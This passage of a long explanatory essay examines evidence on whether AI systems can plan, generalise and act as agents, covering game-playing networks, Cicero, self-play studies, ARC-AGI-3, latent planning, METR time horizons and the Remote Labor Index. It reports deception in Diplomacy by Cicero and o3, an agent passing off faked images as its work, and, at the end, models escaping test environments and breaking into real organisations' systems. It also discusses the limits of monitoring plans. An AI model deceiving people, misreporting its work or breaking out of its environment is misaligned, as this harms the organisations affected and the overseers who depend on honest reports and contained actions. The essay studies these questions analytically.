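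On this basis, the researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The label is defensible, but the network compares routes crudely. It favours whichever route connects a box to a target first, without adding up the steps in each. That route is usually the shorter one, but the researchers could exploit this method to make the network take the longer one. The network still passes Carlsmith's less demanding test for agentic planning, since people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner.

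### A world that ends at the edge of the board

Leela's input is the positions of the pieces and a few facts such as which side may still castle. The Sokoban network receives a ten-by-ten-pixel picture, with one pixel for each square, including the outer walls, and can move in four directions. Neither network gets any information about the computer it runs on, the people who could switch it off or its training. Leela represents its opponent only as a source of possible replies. Neither network has a model of itself or of human beings, and having one would not improve its moves.

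Systems that learned more complicated games had the same limit. In 2019 AlphaStar reached the top rank, Grandmaster, in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five. Both games hide much of the map and require long campaigns under time pressure. But OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of Dota's more than 100 characters, and neither system could play the other's game or do anything outside games.

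The second of Kokotajlo's four questions is whether training rewards a skill. For planning, these studies show that it can, and that game training can reward looking ahead strongly enough for a network to learn it. Sokoban provides the clearer evidence because Leela learned from the results of a search program. The studies also show that planning on a board needs neither a large network nor an especially long training run. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, about an eightieth of Leela's 109 million, and most of its gain from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps.

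The answer to the second question is no for situational awareness, persuasion and hacking, at least for chess and Sokoban. OmegaStar would need to apply the planning it learned from games to the world it learned about from text, and we cannot tell whether it would do so by studying networks trained only on chess or Sokoban.

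## Language models that play games: Cicero, self-play and ARC-AGI-3

OmegaStar's skill at games would have to carry over to the world outside them. Researchers can test for this kind of transfer by training a language model on a game and checking whether it also gets better at mathematics, programming or other tasks.

### Cicero, a text predictor steered by a planner

Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, is the best-known early system to combine language with game playing. It plays only Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players bargain in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Players can break their promises, but winning without allies is hard.

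Cicero's two main parts were a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which wrote the messages, and a separate planning module, which chose the moves. The language model was trained on internet text and then on the messages from about 40,000 online Diplomacy games. The planning module was trained on records of human games and through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play, because human allies find it hard to work with a player trained only through self-play.

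Cicero's planning module used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, then looked for moves that would work well against those predictions. It gave the language model an "intent", made up of the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it would try to get the other player to make. The language model wrote a message to match, and filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

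Suppose Cicero was playing France and planned to attack Belgium with German support. The intent would contain both moves, and Cicero would send Germany a message requesting the support. If Germany replied that it needed the army against Russia, the planning module would lower its estimate of the chance of support and might choose another move.

Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

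Researchers disagree about whether Cicero deceived other players. Meta described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. It based its messages on the moves it planned at the time, although it could change its plan later. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues rejected Meta's description in a survey of AI deception. In one of their examples, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. A change of plan doesn't explain this, because Cicero reassured England after making the agreement with Germany. Park and colleagues say a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs to serve some goal other than the truth, whether or not it intends to lie. Meta replied that Cicero was purely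 a research project and that its models could only play Diplomacy.

Cicero's results are weaker evidence of skill at persuasion than they appear. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people in 2024 and found that it won through strategy, with only limited ability to persuade and deceive. Its planning also isn't evidence of what text prediction can produce, because Meta's engineers built the planning module separately from the language model.

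Language models can now play Diplomacy without such a module. In 2025 Alex Duffy and colleagues released software that describes the board in text and lets ordinary models negotiate and give orders, with no special training on the game. Larger models played best. In games that Duffy staged between models, OpenAI's o3 did well by making and breaking alliances, and its private notes included plans to mislead a partner. It deceived only other models, but its skills came from its general training.

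### Self-play on three small games

OmegaStar needed transfer in the opposite direction, from games to everything else. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale. They trained language models by self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

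Self-play causes a problem if one side has an advantage. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an average result of 0.4, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Rewarding every win equally would then partly reward the model for having moved first. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average $b$ for each role in each game and train on the difference

$$A = R - b$$

where $R$ is the result. A win is then worth 0.6 to the first player and 1.4 to the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and their scores on the outside tests fell.

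With it, every model that Liu and colleagues tried improved on the outside tests, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Training before the games | Average before, % | Average after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base model | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base model | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base model | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 |
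| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The base models gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points, and the other two gained 2 or less. Much of the benefit probably comes from practice at reasoning step by step and then committing to an answer, which the other two had already had. If so, the games mostly brought out abilities that the base models had gained in pretraining but used unreliably.

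Still, the type of practice matters. Training the smallest model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger one raised its average to only 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent, one of Google's small Gemini models, also helped less than self-play. The model's win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5%, probably because it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the opponent kept improving.

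Some of the reasoning habits seemed to carry over from games to mathematics. The model learned to go through possible cases one by one and to work out expected values. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player holding the jack, the lowest card, loses two chips by calling a bet and one by folding. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, unsurprisingly, since few mathematics problems call for them.

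A higher score on a game doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned the specific skill the game rewards. Truth and Deception, one of the other games tested, rewards misleading the other player. After practice at negotiation, the smallest model's win rate against a fixed Gemini opponent rose from 49.6% to 82.8%. Training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no talking and no hidden information, raised it almost as much, to 79.9%. An ordinary instruction-trained model won 75.5% of the time without any of this practice. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from playing more competently in general.

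Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, repeated the experiment with the smallest model and the same games, using SPIRAL's published code. Over the same eight tests, their scores average 33.1% before training and 37.5% after, a gain of only 4.4 points compared with SPIRAL's 10.5. The score stayed at 10% on one mathematics competition, AIME 2024, and fell from 50% to 45% on another, AMC 2023. These tests are short, so a few problems can change the result a lot, but the difference between the two average gains is a reason to treat SPIRAL's larger figure with caution.

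Their own method, Stratagem, changes what training rewards. A win can come from a rule that is useful only in one game, such as "king beats queen", or from reasoning that would also work elsewhere, such as listing the cases and comparing their expected values. GPT-4 scores the model's written reasoning on how general it is, $\varphi$, and on how well it develops over the game, $\psi$. Training then uses

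$$A_{\text{new}} = A \cdot \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

where $A$ is SPIRAL's adjusted result. If $\varphi$ is 0, winning by itself earns nothing. If it is 1, the win counts in full.

Stratagem raised the average on the eight tests to 43.3%. The model's score rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024 (from three problems to six), from 50% to 60% on AMC 2023, and from 67.9% to 77.9% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. SPIRAL had already reached 77.4% on HumanEval. Stratagem is a better way to train a small model, but it is weaker evidence for OmegaStar because it rewards the model both for winning the game and for showing what the researchers decided was good general reasoning.

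### How far the gains reach

The outside tests so far were mostly text questions about mathematics and science. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model that can process images as well as text and trained it on two visual games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves in positions taken from recorded games. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to judge whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

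After the model trained on both games, its average score on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. A similar model that other researchers had trained on mathematics averaged 50.1%. The game-trained model's score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions in subjects from art to medicine, rose from 54.3% to 58.0%, but its score on a harder version of MMMU barely changed.

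Xie and colleagues also varied the training on Snake, which helps to show where the gains came from:

| Training on Snake | Mathematics, % | Arithmetic with pictured blocks, % | Geometry, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Reward, with hints on how to reason | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Reward, without the hints | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Reward for matching random moves | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
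| Imitation of correct answers | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

Rewarding random answers produced little improvement, so the content of the game mattered, not just the process of training. Learning from reward also mattered, because imitating correct answers on the same positions made the model worse at mathematics and geometry.

But the hints, which GPT-4o had written, also mattered. They included mathematical advice, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating its distance along the grid. Without them, the model gained only 0.3 points in mathematics. It still improved greatly on the test with pictured blocks, which is closer to the game because both require keeping track of objects in a picture.

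The model also nearly doubled its total score across seven Atari games it had never trained on. About 70% of the increase came from Ms. Pacman, the game most like Snake, since in both the player steers through a confined space and collects things. The model's score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of games. It contains more than 360 tasks, including mazes, dungeons, arcade games and survival games, all drawn as grids of text symbols. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 of the tasks and compared it with two copies trained in the same way, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. The main test was Reasoning Gym, which generates puzzles in algebra, geometry, graphs and other subjects.

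Before the extra training, the model solved 56.0% of the puzzles. Training on programming raised this to 59.0%, on mathematics to 62.3%, and on games to 63.5%. Some of the puzzles are games, but in a test with a shorter limit on answers, training on games also raised the score on the puzzles that aren't games, from 48.5% to 58.1%.

Part of this may have come from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 22.6% before training to 6.5% afterwards. The lead over mathematics training also disappeared when the researchers allowed less room to reason. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained only one model under each condition, so another run might change the order of the top two.

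Training the model on a hundred varied games produced almost no improvement outside the puzzles. On recent mathematics competitions, its score went from 78.6% to 78.4%. Of the outside tests, repairing software is the closest to hacking, since it requires working through unfamiliar code over many steps, and the model did not get noticeably better at it. Its score went from 9.6% to 7.2% on a set of real software repairs and from 8.0% to 8.9% on a harder set, and neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

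OmegaStar would play 300 times as many games with a far larger network, so these experiments don't show that it would fail. They somewhat support Kokotajlo's guess that skills learned in one game carry over to other games and to some puzzles. None of them tested the skills that would let OmegaStar act against its overseers.

### Reasoning or surface patterns?

A better score also doesn't show what the model has learned. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) examined the internal workings of three small language models (up to 1.5 billion parameters) as they learned tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions that can arise in play, so a program can work out the best move in each one, and the models earned reward for choosing it.

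The models learned to play fairly well, and the largest found a best move in 74% of the positions it had not trained on. But its skill depended heavily on how the researchers presented the board. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when they drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in sentences. Rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the problem, but the model chose matching moves only 57% of the time.

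Nagar and Tan then trained probes to read different facts from the model's activity. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1 before and after the model's training. A probe for the strategic situation, such as whether the player could force a win or had to block, scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. Training made the stage of the game more prominent in the model's activity but didn't make strategic facts easier to read. They concluded that the model had become better at using what was already in the prompt.

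In the Sokoban network, by contrast, readable plans appeared during training. The two results are not quite comparable, because a language model can also reason in the text it writes before it answers. Nagar and Tan took their readings at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they would have missed any plans it worked out while writing. They also rewarded single moves with known answers, whereas SPIRAL's models had to play whole games against an improving opponent.

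The study shows that a model can improve a great deal at a game without any visible improvement in its grasp of strategy. It doesn't refute the claim that games can teach reasoning, and it didn't test whether anything the model learned carried over to other tasks. Finding out whether larger models behave the same way would require repeating the measurements while they write out their reasoning.

### ARC-AGI-3 and games that nobody explains

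Small models trained on a few games may be a poor guide to what the largest models can do in a game they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures that directly. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games, most of them secret. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use at most a few keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning.

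A player has to experiment to learn what each action does, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. In later levels, players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them completed every level, usually within minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI system needs $a$, the level is worth

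$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, after which the test cuts it off. Later levels count for more. Solving only the first of five levels, as efficiently as a person, earns about 7% for that game. Blind trial and error therefore scores almost nothing.

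In March 2026, the best of the leading models on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which lets a model keep notes from one turn to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and this was the figure OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it also became the first model to reach 100%, using the adapted set-up.

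In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the September result to the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The adapted harness does account for the last 37 points, but the model had already scored 62.7% without it.

Harnesses can greatly affect a model's score. In early tests that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers had designed around other games in the public set, but it stayed at 0% on another game. The way a game is presented matters too. In tests by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, an OpenAI model playing the survival game Craftax earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when the surroundings appeared as a grid of symbols and 0.3% when they appeared as a list of coordinates. As with Leela's puzzles, a model can have an ability and still score low.

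The standard score is better for comparing models with people who have had no preparation. The adapted score also matters for judging what an AI system could do in practice, because developers adapt the software around the agents they sell.

According to ARC Prize's posts, which Marcus (2026) quotes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels and kept compact notes on each game, including the lengths of moving parts and what each control did. This looks like the planning with a model of the world that Carlsmith had in mind, and Astra had to build its model of each game for itself. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, found the result impressive but was unsure how robust the ability was, and expected Astra to have more trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

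It is unclear from the scores what produced the skill. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could include practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' training data, by accident or design, already included many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle from one of those tests as a grid of numbers, the model correctly used the test's colour code, although the prompt did not mention it. To find out whether Astra's skill came from practice on similar games, OpenAI would have to train a model without them and test it.

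*ARC-AGI-3* also doesn't test most of the skills an AI system would need to take power. Its games exclude language, numbers and cultural symbols so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. The model has nobody to negotiate with, and the game doesn't change while the model thinks. Most games take a person only a few minutes, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can pursue a goal for days while people respond to what it does.

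## How text predictors came to plan and to act as agents

GPT-6 Astra was first trained to predict text, yet it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and plan its way through it. A common objection is that a text predictor cannot plan or want anything, because it only continues a document. If so, Astra's planning must have come from later training or from the software around the model. Researchers have looked for plans inside language models, as they did with chess and Sokoban networks, and found some, but most are very short.

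### The simulator view and its critics

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a base model to the laws of physics. Physical laws govern how a stone falls and how a thief runs away, but the laws themselves have no goals. Similarly, a base model can continue the words of a con artist or a saint without being either. The goals belong to the characters, and a new prompt can introduce a character with the opposite goals.

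*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, gives the example of a person who asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. It had only kept its answers consistent, without choosing one object at the start as a human player would.

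Critics reply that prediction demands more than this. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that people write with purposes, so a good predictor has to infer them. If a character in a novel has quietly sold her furniture and emptied her bank account, the next page is more likely to mention a train ticket than a new sofa. A network that represents her plan to leave will predict that page better. Eliezer Yudkowsky added in 2023 that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a network would have to factorise it, which is far harder.

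None of this shows that the predictor itself has a goal. A novelist can work out how a murderer would hide a body without wanting anyone dead. But whether a goal belongs to the predictor or to a character it simulates matters more for the predictor's motives than for what it can do. A simulated programmer's code still runs, and a simulated burglar's typed commands can cause a real break-in if software carries them out. The simulator view also fits base models better than models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than likeness to human writing.

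### Planning one word ahead

Shanahan's chatbot had not chosen an object before naming it. Researchers can check whether a language model has chosen a word in advance by looking at its internal activity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as having an internal representation of a later word or idea. The representation must both cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and cause it to write the text in between so that the word fits (backward planning).

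The main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model might complete with "an accountant". English uses "a" much more often than "an", so a model that picked each word without planning ahead would tend to write "a", and might then have to continue with "bookkeeper". To choose "an" because "accountant" comes next, the model has to represent "accountant" before it writes "an".

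The definition is meant to exclude cases that only look like planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer can predict its output far ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" has not affected the word in between.

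Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between. When the prompt described five dogs, four of which had left, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one remained and still write "there are 1 dog".

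Hanna and Ameisen then broke the models' activity into features, components that each tend to respond to one concept. A feature for "accountant" was active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "a" or "an". When they set such features to zero, models that had correctly written "an" did worse. When a model had failed to write "an", multiplying the features by five greatly improved its performance, while boosting random features did not help. Most of the effect passed through other features that promote "a" or "an", so it didn't come just from the network storing "accountant" and "an" in similar ways.

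### Planning a line of verse

Rhyming requires planning further ahead, because a poet who reaches the end of a line without a rhyme in mind may have no good way to finish it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began its next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model changed the middle of the line to suit a new ending and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

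Hanna and Ameisen found much less of this kind of planning in Qwen-3. The largest model rhymed about 60% of its couplets, but it usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it used information from the end of the first line to match the sound. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the larger models ended on the new sound about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before it made the new rhyme no easier to reach, so the models showed forward planning without clear backward planning. They made some short plans, such as one for "night" before writing "in the night", but planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest model.

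Maar, Paperno and colleagues had reached a more generous conclusion in *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines of couplets ending in one sound and those ending in another. They then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line and let the model write the second. After a line about a bird's wing, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

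To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. In a similar test with questions, steering a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often. This happened in all 23 models, and the effects were generally stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

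Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal, which goes further than their evidence. A line about a bird makes "sing" a likely word whether or not the model planned for it. Steering at the last word of the first line may also work by making the model treat that line as if it had ended differently, in which case the researchers in effect changed the prompt, not a plan. The result with "a" and "an" is more convincing, but the plan is only one word long. Shifting how often a model writes "an" is also easier than getting it to write "an" when it should, which may be why Maar and colleagues found planning at 1 billion parameters while Hanna and Ameisen found almost none at that size.

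*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) compared the information that models hold with the information they use, in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, before the second line began. Ma and Rui then used activation patching to swap the activity at the line break for activity from a prompt with a different rhyme word, such as "fear" in place of "fright".

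In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then rhymed with the substituted word up to 63% of the time. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect because those models still relied on the rhyme word itself. The 63% figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but no other model came close. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the replacement also had almost no effect in a Llama model more than twice as large.

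The difference matters for monitoring what a model is planning. In most of these models, a probe at the line break would have detected a plan that the model was not using, and removing that plan would have changed nothing. A model that keeps going back to the rhyme word is meeting a requirement visible in the prompt, whereas a stored plan could concern something that appears nowhere in the text.

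### Where the planning came from

The same model can plan on one task and not on another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet without planning its rhyme but sometimes planned when it wrote code. When asked to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, the model wrote a comma partway through a command because it was going to specify the second item several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed features for that later token, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

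The base version of Gemma-2-2B also planned, though less effectively. Nainani and colleagues concluded that training it to follow instructions had refined an existing ability. Contrary to the objection, then, training on text prediction alone can produce some planning, though it seems to reward planning only weakly.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why. Suppose a network fails to foresee "accountant" and gives "an" a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.8, which raises its loss on that token from 0.22 to 1.61. The training text then supplies "an", and "accountant" becomes easy to predict, so the network never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes "a" instead of "an" has to continue from there, and the reward depends on the whole answer. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect reinforcement learning to put more pressure on models to plan, but they did not test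 this.

### From predictor to agent

Carlsmith had in mind plans far longer than a word or a line. The agents of 2026 keep their longer plans mostly in text, and developers had to add several things to the predictor to make that possible.

Given the message "Our booking page shows the wrong date. Please fix it.", a base model may continue with a second complaint, a sarcastic reply or the rest of a forum thread, since any of these could follow in real text. Developers first train the model to imitate helpful answers. On the simulator view, this training picks out one character, an assistant who tries to do what the user asks. The model now reliably gives advice about the date, but it may do so without working through the problem, and it has no way to check its advice.

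A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a system cannot do principled reasoning on its own. But writing out its steps gives a model more computation, because each extra token brings another pass through the network, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced. For example, when debugging a website, a model can write down that the server already converts times to the customer's time zone, and then find that the page converts them again.

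Written reasoning also lets people read the plan, though it may not show what determined the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models they had biased towards a wrong answer often justified it without mentioning what had influenced them.

Reinforcement learning on tasks lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes. Training by imitation teaches little about this because the examples mostly show good answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate example answers. The model's score on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write much longer solutions and to recheck earlier steps. The pretraining text presumably contained examples of people checking their work, and the reward made checking common because it led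 to right answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that nobody wanted.

Tools let the model act by writing text. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, such as one to open a file, a program connected to the model carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there. This lets it open the booking page's code, change it, run the tests and read the error messages.

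Memory files let agents work on longer jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and old commands and error messages soon fill the space. An agent can write notes to a file and read them later, so on the second day it doesn't retry a fix that failed on the first. Notes also keep a goal in place from one run of the model to the next, much like the file of goals that Amp passes from call to call.

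Subagents are additional copies of the model that each take on part of the job, with their own instructions and their own space for text. One could search the code for every place that handles dates while another writes tests. They save time, and one copy can catch another's errors.

People wrote the software that gives models tools, memory and subagents. They could have connected it to GPT-3, but GPT-3's errors would have accumulated over a long task. Better pretraining and reinforcement learning made later models reliable enough for the software to be useful. Developers now also train models to use it, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

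### METR's time horizons

The non-profit METR measures how far this reliability extends. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time $t$ increases:

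$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. If $h$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 73% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, but the model may finish them much faster.

The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

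| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

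Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that looked too low. On 20 November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be seven and a half times the horizon of Opus 4.5, which came out about ten months before Astra.

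The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In METR's January set of 228 tasks, only 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

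Multiplying task length by the same factor also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger doubt is whether the recent gains extend to tasks that software can't check. Software can check most programming work automatically, which makes that work easy to test and to reward in training. METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and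 did worse than people. We would expect these results if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had produced much of the recent improvement.

Horizons also look much shorter on AI companies' own work. OpenAI and Google have estimated the length of tasks their models can complete with 80% success in internal use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Internal tasks are messier than METR's, so each measure could be accurate for its own kind of work.

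### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on jobs that people were paid to do. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare this work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

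When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the agents were run. By July, the agents were using a loop in which a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for its rivals.

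The need for human judges suggests that AI agents still can't reliably tell good work from bad, which would also make it hard for them to correct their own. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges, the judges put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

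The index also gave little support to the idea that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. A week-long programming job with clear tests may be easier for an agent than an afternoon of design work that has to please a client. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried to automate its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two thirds of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none did the work to the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

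## Three Claude models that had to judge whether a target was real

An agent that works alone for hours may have to judge whether the computers it can reach are part of an exercise or belong to somebody outside it. In 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, either after judging this wrongly or after judging it correctly and carrying on. Anthropic published much of what the models wrote while they were deciding and later replayed the decisions, so these cases are useful evidence of how far situational awareness had developed.

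### Six runs among 141,006

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

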